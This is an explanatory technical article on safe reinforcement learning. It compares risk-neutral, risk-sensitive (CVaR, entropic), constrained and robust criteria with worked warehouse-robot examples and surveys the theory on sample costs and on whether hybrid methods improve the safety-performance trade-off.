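# Safety, performance, robustness and generality in learning agents: the trade-off and whether hybrid methods reduce it

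## Safety, performance, robustness and generality, and how each is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, data-centre cooling, finance and medical treatment, and developers of large language models use it for fine-tuning. People who use such an agent usually want it to score well on average (performance), avoid accidents (safety), keep working when conditions change (robustness) and handle tasks it did not meet in training (generality). A common claim in the field is that no single family of training methods achieves all four aims, and that hybrids of several families come closer but are harder to compute, train and understand. Every part of that claim depends on how the aims are measured, and researchers agree less on the measures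 than on the terms.

A wheeled robot might carry parcels across a warehouse floor where people also walk. Several times a second, it measures its own position and speed and the positions of the people nearby, which make up the state. It then picks an action, which consists of a speed and a steering angle, and it earns one point of reward for every parcel it delivers. At first it steers more or less at random. The learning algorithm raises the probability of choices that led to reward, and after many simulated shifts the robot drives with some skill.

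The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a reward r(s, a), and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. The return is the total reward over one episode, which for the robot is one shift:

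R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, lets later rewards count for less. The return differs from shift to shift because people move around differently each day, so algorithms usually work with its average under the policy, E_π[R]. Some papers also call this average the "return", but the distinction matters when rare bad shifts are a concern.

The warehouse owner cares about more than deliveries, so a designer can add a second signal, called the cost, such as one unit each time the robot passes within half a metre of a person. Subtracting a penalty from the reward would have a similar effect, but the designer would have to decide how many parcels a close pass is worth. A budget avoids this by limiting the cost directly, for example to an average of at most two close passes per shift. An MDP with a cost and a budget is called a constrained MDP. *A Survey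 of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and calls it the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning in recent years.

All of this describes a single environment. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in training and in use. For example, cleaners may wax the floor so that the wheels slip, or twice as many people may walk the aisles in December.

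### Putting numbers on the four aims

Performance is the easiest of the four to measure. It is the agent's mean return in the environment it was trained for, without any shift, and is usually called nominal performance.

Safety can be measured in several ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) catalogues seven ways to write a safety constraint. The most popular caps the expected total cost of an episode. Others cap the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state, or require the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability one. A cap on expected cost can admit agents with very different failure rates. Suppose one robot passes too close to someone once in every shift, while another has no close passes for nine shifts and ten in the tenth. If each close pass has a cost of one, both robots average one per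 shift and meet a cap of one, but the first fails in every shift and the second in 10% of them. A very small cap does limit the failure rate, because the probability of at least one unsafe event can never exceed the expected number of such events. If a robot averages 0.01 close passes per shift, at most 1% of shifts contain one. With a cap of 20, the inequality gives no useful limit, because a probability can never exceed one anyway.

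A unit of cost also means different things in different tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, has five kinds of cost. An agent that breaks a speed limit incurs a fixed unit each time, while one that rises above a height limit incurs a cost that grows with the excess. Researchers therefore tend to set the budget task by task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead tested a single budget of 20 on six simulated control tasks. On two of them, every method's return fell to nearly zero, so the methods could not be meaningfully compared on those tasks.

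When failures are rare, a test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the robot completes 300 independent test shifts without a collision. If the probability of a collision is p per shift, the chance of this record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 0.05 and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ 3/300, or 1%. A robot with a collision rate above 1% would produce such a record less than one time in twenty, but a robot with a rate of 0.5% would produce it fairly often. In general, zero failures in n independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, so engineers would need about 30,000 clean shifts to support a rate below one in 10,000. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug trials, recommends it for samples above 30 and warns against concluding that a treatment is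 harmless after detecting no adverse events. The guide also raises the question of how thorough the detection was, which matters equally for a robot whose sensors count the collisions. The bound applies only to the conditions sampled in the trials, so 300 clean shifts on a dry floor don't bound the collision rate on a waxed one.

Robustness is measured by repeating the performance and safety measurements under shift. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that authors use "robust" fairly consistently to mean able to cope with uncertainty or variation in the environment. They found that "safe" has many more meanings, including consistent performance, respect for constraints, a correctly chosen objective, and openness to human intervention. Robustness should be judged by the level under shift, not the size of the drop. A robot that delivers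 20 parcels on any floor loses nothing when the floor changes, but on a waxed floor it still does worse than one whose deliveries fall from 100 to 60. The safety cost also needs measuring again, since a policy that stayed within its limit in training can exceed it on a slippery surface.

Generality is the vaguest of the four. It is how well an agent performs on tasks, budgets and environments outside its training set. For the parcel robot, this could mean restocking shelves, finding its way in a building with another floor plan, or obeying a budget of one close pass after training with a budget of two. Adaptation to new budgets is the easiest of these to test. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) reports reward and cost side by side for methods that adapt to different cost budgets, and separately compares them with methods that do not. There is no sharp line between generality and robustness.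 A waxed floor seems a matter of robustness and a new building a matter of generality, but it is unclear how to classify a new building with a waxed floor.

### The families of methods

The usual classification of methods comes from *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), which divides them by what they change. Some methods change the criterion that the agent optimises. The survey groups these criteria into worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and other criteria, the last mostly from financial engineering. Other methods keep the criterion and change how the agent explores while it learns, using demonstrations, advice from a teacher, or a risk measure that steers it away from dangerous actions. Wachi and colleagues and Kushwaha and colleagues both restate the four groups of criteria.

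Risk-neutral methods are the baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning:

max_π E_π[R]

Only the average matters. A robot that delivers 100 parcels every day and one that alternates between 200 and none score the same.

Risk-sensitive methods replace the average with another summary of the distribution of returns, a risk measure. A common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over the worst stated fraction α of outcomes:

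max_π CVaR_α(R)

With α at 5%, the robot's CVaR over 100 shifts is the mean score of its five worst. An older measure is the exponential utility, (1/β) log E_π[exp(βR)], which for small β is approximately E_π[R] + (β/2) Var(R). A negative β penalises variability and a positive β rewards it. The survey by García and Fernández uses the opposite sign in its general definition, so readers comparing papers need to check the convention. Unlike CVaR, a variance penalty counts unusually good shifts against the robot as heavily as unusually bad ones.

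Constrained methods keep the average as the aim and limit the total cost C by the budget d:

max_π E_π[R] subject to E_π[C] ≤ d

Most algorithms handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, training the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost. After each round, the algorithm updates the multiplier using λ ← max(0, λ + η(E_π[C] − d)), where η is a small step size. λ rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget d and falls when the cost is below it. At λ = 0.5, a close pass cancels half the reward for one parcel. The limit applies to the average cost, and the agent may exceed it during training. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee of safety, either during training or after convergence, for two widely used algorithms of this kind, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

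Robust methods start from the suspicion that the model is wrong. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U of possible transition probabilities, and the policy has to do well under the worst member:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} E_{π,P}[R]

An MDP with such a set is a robust MDP. For the parcel robot, U might contain every floor from dry to freshly waxed. The robot's policy depends heavily on the choice of U. The set must include the floor the robot will actually meet, but if it is too large, the robot will crawl to guard against floors that do not exist. The choice among risk-neutral, risk-sensitive, constrained and robust criteria can change which of two policies ranks higher.

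A safety filter works differently, on single actions at the moment of use. The policy proposes an action a_π, and the filter carries out the nearest action that it classes as safe:

a = the member of A_safe(s) that minimises ‖a − a_π‖²

The filter leaves a safe proposed action unchanged. The safe set A_safe(s) is hard to compute because it must exclude both actions that hit someone now and actions that leave too little room to brake later. Some filters simulate each candidate action and discard those that end in a violation. A shield is a filter computed from a formal model, usually one with finitely many states. A backup controller is a simple, trusted controller, such as "brake and stand still", that takes over when the learned policy is about to leave the safe region. A similar idea appears earlier among the exploration methods in the 2015 survey, where the teacher that advises the agent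 can be a simple controller.

Designers can combine these ingredients in two places. An objective-level hybrid puts two or more of risk, constraint and robustness into one training problem. A robust constrained version for the parcel robot would be

max_π min_{P ∈ U} E_{π,P}[R] subject to max_{P ∈ U} E_{π,P}[C] ≤ d

in which the worst case for reward and the worst case for cost may well be different floors. An architectural hybrid leaves the training problem alone, or nearly so, and runs the learned policy together with a separate filter, planner or backup controller. The expense falls in different places. Combining objectives complicates training but leaves one policy to run at the end, whereas a filter needs a trustworthy model and computing time at every step. Nothing stops a designer from doing both.

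### Moving along the frontier or pushing it outward

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines for agents with several objectives. A policy on the frontier cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on another.

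Suppose method A produces a robot that delivers 100 parcels per shift with ten close passes, and method B produces one that delivers 90 with two. Neither dominates. To find out whether B is the better method, someone has to retrain A under a budget of two close passes. If A then delivers 95 parcels, B's robot lies inside A's frontier. If A delivers only 80, B has pushed the frontier outward, at least at that budget. The original two results are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which method is better. A method reduces the trade-off only if it pushes the frontier outward. Giving up reward for safety is a move along the frontier, which most constrained methods can make by changing one number. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, for example, one Lagrangian method stayed within each of several budgets and earned less reward as they tightened.

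The environment fixes the best possible frontier, and no training method can move it. A better method can move the frontier that trained agents actually reach, but only as far as they fall short of that limit. In some tasks there is room for improvement. *CRAX* notes that an agent within its budget can still earn more through more refined strategies. For example, a parcel robot might learn to go around a busy aisle instead of slowing down in it. In a task where a simple method already reaches the limit, a hybrid can help only if it adds something new, such as a better sensor or knowledge that the policy did not have.

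Whole frontiers are harder to compare than points. The usual summary is the hypervolume, which for two aims is the area between the frontier and a reference point worse than all of its members. *Improving the Data Efficiency of Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity through Gradient Assistance* (2023) illustrates the clear case, in which the points of an outer frontier all dominate those of an inner one, so the outer frontier has the larger hypervolume. But a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance, because two frontiers can cross, with one better at tight budgets and the other at loose ones. Which has the larger area then depends partly on where the analyst puts the reference point. Work on language-model agents uses the same definitions, as in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026). A simpler practice is to run each algorithm once per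 task and note which ones no other algorithm in the test dominates. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built on operations-research problems, reports results this way, which avoids merging reward and cost into one score. It found no algorithm that was best on both across all tasks. However, an algorithm can be undominated simply because it is extreme, with very high reward and very high cost.

### The claim about hybrids

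*A Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Hosni and Asuai, 2026) sorts methods into risk-neutral, risk-sensitive, robust and safe reinforcement learning. It makes the common claim that none is best across all risks and domains, since each faces a trade-off between safety, performance, robustness and generality, and that hybrid strategies are "probably more balanced, though they bring complexity to computation, convergence and interpretability". Its conclusion calls hybrid models the most promising direction for the field.

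The review appeared on Preprints.org on 28 January 2026 without peer review. It covers literature from 2018 to 2024 and follows PRISMA, the standard reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, "where applicable". It does not report its search terms, the number of studies it includes or any pooled effect sizes, and it does not define generality. It also does not compare measured results for hybrids with those for their component methods, and mostly treats hybrids as future work. The claim about hybrids is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that the review does not test.

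Hosni and Asuai group shields and constrained MDPs under safe reinforcement learning and credit both with hard guarantees during learning and deployment. A shield with a correct model can provide such guarantees, but a constrained MDP only limits an average, which is much weaker. Because they already include shields in safe reinforcement learning, they would classify a learned policy behind a shield as a single approach, although it is an architectural hybrid in the sense given above. Evidence about such systems can therefore support or undermine the claim, depending on whether they are classified as hybrids.

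With four aims, it is almost automatic that no family of methods wins on all of them. Each added aim makes it harder for one policy to dominate another, and a method can avoid being dominated by leading on just one. The claim that hybrids are more balanced has more content, but it is ambiguous in the same way that the two warehouse methods were. A hybrid with middling reward and middling safety is "more balanced" than either extreme even if it lies well inside the frontier of a plain constrained method. The claim is interesting only if a hybrid beats its own component methods at the same budget and under the same shift, after comparable effort tuning each.

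## Why different risk criteria choose different policies, and when they agree

Risk criteria can favour different policies even in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a delivery robot has to pick one of three routes. Route A is a short cut that returns 10 points, except in the 5% of runs that end in a crash and return −20. Route B returns 8, except in the 1% of runs that crash and return −20. Route C is the long way round, where the robot never crashes and always gets 5. The last two columns of the table show the results if the crash rates of A and B are ten percentage points higher than the designer estimated.

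| Route | Mean return | Crash rate | CVaR, worst 5% | Worst-case mean | Worst-case crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 5% | −20 | 5.5 | 15% |
| B | 7.72 | 1% | 2.4 | 4.92 | 11% |
| C | 5 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 0% |

### Five criteria, three answers

A designer who maximises the mean chooses A. One who allows at most 1% of runs to crash must rule out A and chooses B, the better of the two remaining routes. Adding a penalty of between 19.5 and 272 points per crash has the same effect as the limit, because it gives B the highest mean. A would still have the highest mean with a smaller penalty, and C would with a larger one.

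CVaR over the worst 5% favours C. The worst 5% of A's runs are all crashes. B's worst 5% are the 1% that crash and another 4% that go well, so their average is (1 × (−20) + 4 × 8)/5 = 2.4. But C is best only for fractions below about 9%. B is best from there to about 61%, and A above that. Two designers who both use CVaR, but with different fractions, can therefore disagree as much as a cautious designer and a risk-neutral one.

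A designer who uses the robust criterion, maximising the worst-case mean return, chooses A even though it crashes most. Ten extra percentage points of crashes lower A's mean return by 3 points and B's by 2.8, which leaves worst-case means of 5.5 for A, 4.92 for B and 5 for C. A's mean starts high enough to remain the highest after this loss. If the crash rates could be more than about 11.7 percentage points too low, C would become the robust choice. B is never the robust choice, whatever the size of the error. A designer who wants the 1% limit to hold even in the worst case can choose only C.

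Combining criteria can change which of the three routes is chosen, but it does not add a new one. For example, if a designer maximises the average of the mean and the CVaR, A scores −5.75, B scores 5.06 and C scores 5, so B wins narrowly. Other weights or an added worst-case limit would select A or C, and some combinations might favour choosing between routes at random. No combination makes it possible to earn more than 7.72 with a crash rate of 1%.

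### What a sensor changes

Now suppose that A crashes only when its floor is wet, which is 10% of the time, and that half the runs over a wet floor end in a crash, which matches the crash rate of 5%. If the robot has a perfect wetness sensor, it can take A when the floor is dry and C when it is wet. Its mean return is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, and it never crashes. The mean is higher than A's and the crash rate is as low as C's, so the frontier has moved outward.

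The criteria also no longer conflict, because the robot with the sensor comes first or joint first on all five in the example. If route A's crash rate were ten points higher, meaning the floor was wet 30% of the time, this robot would still average 8.5 without crashing. Its CVaR over the worst 5% is 5, the same as C's.

With a less reliable sensor, the criteria no longer all choose the same policy. If the sensor misses a tenth of wet floors, the mean is 9.4 and the crash rate is 0.5%, both still better than for A or B. But the CVaR falls to 2.5, so a designer who uses CVaR would go back to C. If the floor is also wet 30% of the time, the robot crashes in 1.5% of runs, which exceeds the 1% limit.

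Even a perfect sensor doesn't remove every trade-off. If B's crashes don't depend on whether the floor is wet, the robot could take B instead of C when A is wet. That would raise the mean to about 9.77, but with a crash rate of 0.1%.

The improvement came from new information. If a hybrid's safety component has its own sensor or model of the environment, comparing the hybrid with a plain policy that lacks it measures the value of the extra information together with the value of combining methods. To separate the two, experimenters would have to give the plain policy the same information.

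### CVaR is itself a worst case

Risk-sensitive methods guard against bad luck and robust methods against a wrong model, but mathematically they overlap a great deal. CVaR can be written as a worst case over altered probabilities:

CVaR_α(R) = min_ξ E[ξR], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ is a weight that multiplies the probability of each outcome. We can see why the formula holds by imagining an opponent who chooses these weights. Each weight can be at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must add up to one. The opponent does the most harm by giving the worst outcomes a weight of 1/α until no probability is left to assign, which happens after exactly the worst fraction α. All other outcomes get a weight of zero. The new mean is therefore the average over the worst fraction α, which is the definition of CVaR.

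At α = 5% the opponent can multiply probabilities by 20. A's crash rate rises from 5% to 100%, and B's from 1% to 20%. B's mean is then 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 8 = 2.4, as before.

The formula shows why CVaR and the robust criterion select different routes. Both use a worst case, but over different sets of probabilities. The robust designer added ten points to each crash rate, which tripled A's and multiplied B's by eleven. CVaR multiplies both by up to 20, which penalizes A far more. A robust designer who allowed crash rates up to 20 times the estimate would also have chosen C. So the choice between "risk" and "robustness" matters less than the choice of which errors to guard against. Because CVaR only multiplies the model's probabilities, it gives no protection against accidents to which the model assigns zero probability, such as a flood on route C.

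*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the equivalence to problems with many steps. The opponent changes the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along an episode may not exceed 1/α. In general, each multiplier must be allowed to depend on what has happened so far. If the limit is 20, the opponent can multiply one probability by 20, or two by about 4.5 each, but cannot make the worst outcome happen at every step. An ordinary robust MDP with a separate uncertainty set for each step has no limit shared across steps, so it can lead to much more cautious behaviour.

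The equivalence can also be used to train policies. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) maximise CVaR to make a policy robust to errors in the dynamics. They train a generative model of whole episodes, steer it towards episodes with low returns, and train the policy on the episodes it generates.

### The entropic risk measure and the price of distortion

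The exponential utility from the first section has a similar reading. Many authors call it the entropic risk measure. With the sign chosen so that a larger β > 0 means more caution, it is

ρ_β(R) = −(1/β) log E_q[exp(−βR)] = min_p { E_p[R] + (1/β) KL(p‖q) }

where q is the estimated distribution of outcomes and p is the opponent's altered version. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), a measure of how far p is from q that equals zero only when the two are the same. The opponent may now choose any p that gives no probability to outcomes q rules out, but pays a price for moving away from q. A small β makes distortion expensive and brings the measure close to the mean.

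The second equality follows from a short calculation. Let p* be the distribution proportional to q · exp(−βR), which gives extra probability to bad outcomes. Writing out KL(p‖p*) and rearranging gives, for every p,

E_p[R] + (1/β) KL(p‖q) = ρ_β(R) + (1/β) KL(p‖p*)

The last term is never negative and is zero when p = p*, so the minimum is ρ_β(R) and p* is the opponent's best choice. At β = 0.1, the opponent raises A's crash rate from 5% to about 51%, and B's from 1% to about 14%.

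As β grows, the preferred route changes from A to B at about 0.033 and from B to C at about 0.143. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a robot should explore three rooms evenly, but moving towards one of them may damage it beyond repair. The better policy is to try the dangerous move when β is low and to keep to the two safe rooms when β is high.

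The effect of β depends on the units of reward, which is a drawback. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that the entropic risk measure doesn't scale in proportion to the returns. At β = 0.1 the best route is B, but redefining the points so that every return doubles makes C the best route at the same β. CVaR would rank the routes as before. *RASR* (2022), a paper on combining risk aversion with uncertainty about the model, adds that β is hard to interpret and hard to compare with the levels used for CVaR.

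Entropic value at risk (EVaR) avoids the problem by replacing the penalty with a limit, so the opponent may choose any p with KL(p‖q) ≤ −log α. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) describes EVaR as a good approximation to CVaR, but the two can differ widely when losses are rare and severe. At α = 5%, the opponent can raise B's crash rate to about 77% under EVaR, compared with 20% under CVaR, so B's EVaR is about −13.5 while its CVaR is 2.4. A designer who replaces CVaR with EVaR at the same α may get a much more cautious robot than intended.

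### Regularisation as robustness

Regularisation adds a term to the training objective that depends on the policy, often one that favours some randomness in its choices. Developers mostly use it to stabilise training. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) showed that regularised MDPs are a special case of robust MDPs in which the reward is uncertain.

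A single decision is enough to see how this works. Suppose the true reward for action a is r(a) + η(a), and the designer knows only that the errors η have a combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most ε. The worst-case mean of a policy π is then

min_η Σ π(a)(r(a) + η(a)) = Σ π(a) r(a) − ε‖π‖₂

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The penalty ‖π‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. It equals one for a policy that always takes the same action and is smaller for one that spreads its choices. Maximising the worst case is therefore the same as ordinary training with a bonus for randomness.

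With ε = 2 and the routes' mean returns as rewards, the best policy takes A in about 64% of runs and B in the rest. Splitting runs this way hedges against a mistaken estimate for either route. The policy is robust in the formula's sense, but it would not satisfy anyone who wanted a robot that rarely crashes, because it crashes in about 3.6% of runs.

Uncertain transitions need a different correction, because a wrong transition probability does harm in proportion to how much the possible next states differ in value. Derman and colleagues found that the penalty must therefore also depend on the value function, the expected return from each state, so their "twice regularised" MDPs penalise both the policy and the values. A later paper, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), says that policy regularisation alone accounts only for uncertainty in the reward. It also cites work by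 Eysenbach and Levine that links maximum-entropy methods to robustness against changes in either rewards or transitions, so policy regularisation may also give some protection against changed transitions. Still, a developer who adds a bonus for randomness can't assume that it prepares the robot for such changes, for example a waxed floor.

For errors in what the agent observes, the known results are inequalities. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study small disturbances of the observed state, from sensor noise or an attacker. They showed that three existing regularisers each appear in an upper bound on the return that the worst disturbance can cost. In the simplest bound, the loss is at most

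2 max|r| / (1 − γ)² × D

where D is the average total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the disturbance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of D is 20,000, while the loss can never exceed 200 anyway. The bound thus carries information only when the disturbance changes action probabilities by less than 1% on average. It gives a reason to penalise such changes, but is usually too loose to certify a policy.

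Andam and colleagues also connect robust and constrained training. Training with a fixed regularisation weight is like solving a problem that requires a minimum level of worst-case performance, but with the Lagrange multiplier held fixed. They adjust the multiplier during training, as constrained methods do, so the designer specifies how robust the policy should be instead of guessing a weight.

### Caution over a whole episode

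These equivalences describe how to score a policy, but not how to find the best one, which is harder for CVaR than for the ordinary mean. Most reinforcement learning builds on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an episode and stores one value per state. This works for the mean because the best choice from a state onwards doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but under CVaR the best choice can depend on that history.

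Suppose the robot drops its load before reaching the junction on 2.5% of days, losing 50 points each time, and the designer wants the best CVaR over the worst 5% of days. Days with a dropped load are among the worst 5% whichever route the robot takes, so only the route's average return matters on those days, and A is best. The other half of the worst 5% comes from ordinary days, when a crash would lower the CVaR, so C is best. Taking A after a drop and C otherwise gives a CVaR of ½(−50 + 8.5) + ½(5) = −18.25, compared with −20 for always taking C and −30.75 for always taking A.

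But a robot that has just dropped its load and now maximises the CVaR of its remaining return will take C, against the original plan. Moghimi and Ku, in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* (2026), describe this conflict, which economists and control theorists call time inconsistency. (Whether anyone wants a robot that takes more risks after a bad start is another matter, and may be a reason to choose a different criterion.)

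The example also shows that the robot's position isn't enough to determine its best action, because the best route from the same junction depends on the kind of day. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that CVaR is computationally tractable for a single decision, but that the usual dynamic programming principle fails for a sequence of decisions.

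The standard remedy is to enlarge the state. It uses another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(R) = max_z { z − (1/α) E[max(z − R, 0)] }

For a fixed target z, the designer only has to minimise the expected shortfall below z, which is an average. The shortfall depends on the total return, so the robot must track the reward it has received so far. Moghimi and Ku add two quantities to the state, the discounted reward so far and the current discount factor. Both are continuous, so the agent has more to learn even in a problem with few states. Moghimi and Ku also adjust the target during training. In the example, the right target is 5. On an ordinary day, C meets it exactly. After a dropped load, every outcome falls short, so the route with the highest mean has the smallest expected shortfall.

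Another option is to apply CVaR separately at every step. This allows ordinary dynamic programming, but it changes the objective. An opponent who can multiply probabilities by up to 20 at each of three steps can multiply the probability of a whole episode by up to 8,000. Moghimi and Ku say that many algorithms do this because it is simple, and that the resulting policies may match neither the overall risk preference nor any other consistent one.

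The entropic risk measure does not have this problem. Its key property, given in *RASR*, is that applying it first to the uncertainty that remains after an event and then to the event itself yields the same number as applying it once to the whole. A loss of 50 points lowers every route's score by 50, so their order does not change. In an ordinary MDP, a policy therefore needs to depend only on the current state and the time step, as Santos and colleagues also note. The time step matters because discounting makes later rewards smaller, and the same β produces less caution when the stakes are smaller. Designers thus have to choose between CVaR, whose level is easy to explain, and the entropic risk measure, which is easier to optimise but has a parameter few people can interpret.

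### A popular shortcut that fails

Chow and colleagues had proposed a different enlarged state, which includes the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, instead of the reward so far. After each transition, the level changes according to the weight that the opponent has put on that transition. The risk level is easier to divide into a grid than an unbounded total, and many other researchers adopted the method. The paper included a proof that the method finds the best policy.

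*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. An episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the agent can either accept 0 or take a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. In the second, it receives 10. The objective is CVaR over the worst half of outcomes.

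If the agent accepts 0, the worst half of the outcomes are all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that return −50 and another 30% that return 10. Their average is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error comes from the order of moves. CVaR requires the agent to commit to a policy before the opponent picks the weights, but the decomposition lets the agent pick its action after seeing them. If the opponent puts weight w on the first state, accepting 0 scores 10 − 10w, and gambling scores the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50. An agent that knows w can take the better of the two, so its lowest score is 4, at w = 0.6. An agent that commits first gets a worst case of 0 if it accepts (at w = 1) or −14 if it gambles (at w = 0.4), so the best it can guarantee is 0. The gap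 of 4 doesn't come from rounding, so a finer grid can't close it.

The decomposition is still correct for calculating the CVaR of a fixed policy, the equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted worst case still holds, and methods that track the accumulated reward are unaffected. But Hau and colleagues list several later papers that relied on the faulty step or extended it. They also found that a similar decomposition for EVaR fails even when the policy is fixed. A hybrid algorithm built on a correct equivalence between two criteria is therefore not guaranteed to optimise either one.

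### When the nominal policy is robust enough

Robust methods sometimes offer little benefit. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) bound the difference between the ordinary and the robust optimum. They study agents that run indefinitely, receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and aim for a high long-run average. For each state and action, the true transition probabilities may differ from the estimate by a total variation distance of up to σ. In every environment this allows, the policy must lead to a single recurring set of states, so that the long-run average doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

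Let g₀ be the best average reward in the nominal environment and g_σ the best worst-case average. Yang and colleagues proved that some nominally optimal policy π has a worst-case average g_σ(π) with

g₀ − σH₀ ≤ g_σ(π) ≤ g_σ ≤ g₀

H₀ measures how much the starting state matters. It is the difference in accumulated reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst, when the agent acts optimally, and is set to one if that difference is less than one. H₀ could be around 50 for a robot that needs 50 steps without reward to free itself after getting stuck, but is small for a robot that recovers in two steps.

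The left-hand inequality has a simple explanation. Let h(s) be the advantage of starting in state s. The optimal policy in the nominal environment satisfies

g₀ + h(s) = r(s, π(s)) + E₀[h(s′)]

where E₀ is the average over the next state s′. Moving the transition probabilities by at most σ can lower that average by at most σ times the range of h, which is no more than σH₀. If one then averages the equation over the states that the agent visits in the changed environment, the h terms on both sides cancel. What remains is that the agent earns at least g₀ − σH₀ per step.

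If the designer can tolerate a loss of ε per step, a suitable nominal policy is good enough whenever σH₀ ≤ ε. With H₀ = 20 and σ = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.02. With σ = 0.01, the bound rises to 0.2, which is too high for a designer with a tolerance of 0.05. The nominal policy might still do well, as route A did in the worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. When the agent has to learn the environment from samples, the threshold needs a safety factor. One of the paper's algorithms can use ordinary training only if 7σH₀ ≤ ε.

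The theorem guarantees that a suitable nominally optimal policy exists, but other nominally optimal policies may be worse. A policy can have the best long-run average reward and still choose bad actions in states it never visits in the nominal environment. If a change in the floor sends the robot into those states, those actions will affect its average reward. The bound also covers only average reward, so it does not guarantee that a nominal policy stays within a separate safety limit when the environment shifts.

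## What theory says about the cost of combining objectives

Hosni and Asuai list harder computation and convergence among the drawbacks of hybrid methods. Theorists have quantified parts of both, as well as how much data training needs. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better on the hardest problems of a given kind, while an upper bound shows only that some known algorithm does no worse. Without a lower bound, these difficulties may disappear once someone finds a better algorithm.

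In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm can need more data than the problem requires. In a standard theoretical setup, the learner picks any state and action, and a simulator returns a random next state. There are S states and A actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the aim is a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best from every state. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this takes on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, where γ is the discount factor, and that no algorithm can manage with fewer. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without building a model, needs more samples by another factor of 1/(1 − γ). A variant with less noisy updates reaches the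 lower bound, so the extra factor comes from plain Q-learning rather than from the problem.

### Data

The table compares five problems in this simulator setup, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The third column assumes γ = 0.99. All five amounts have matching lower bounds.

| Problem | Samples needed | Multiple of the ordinary amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Robust, total variation, σ = 0.1 | SA/((1 − γ)²σε²) | 0.1 |
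| Robust, chi-squared, σ = 1 | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100 |
| Constrained, violations up to ε allowed | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 1 |
| Constrained, no violation, margin ζ = 10 | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) | 100 |

The two results on robust training come from *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023). They let the transition probabilities for each state and action differ from the simulator's by up to σ, and measured the difference in two ways. When the difference is measured by total variation distance, robust training never needs more data than ordinary training, and needs less when σ is large.

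This happens because the opponent makes the distant future matter less. With σ = 0.1, it can divert a tenth of the probability to the worst state at every step. If D is the gap in worst-case value between the best and the worst state, then D ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)D, so D is at most about 9, compared with 100 in the ordinary problem. Values that vary less are easier to estimate, so the robust learner needs less data. However, it is solving a more pessimistic problem, in which planning far ahead brings little benefit.

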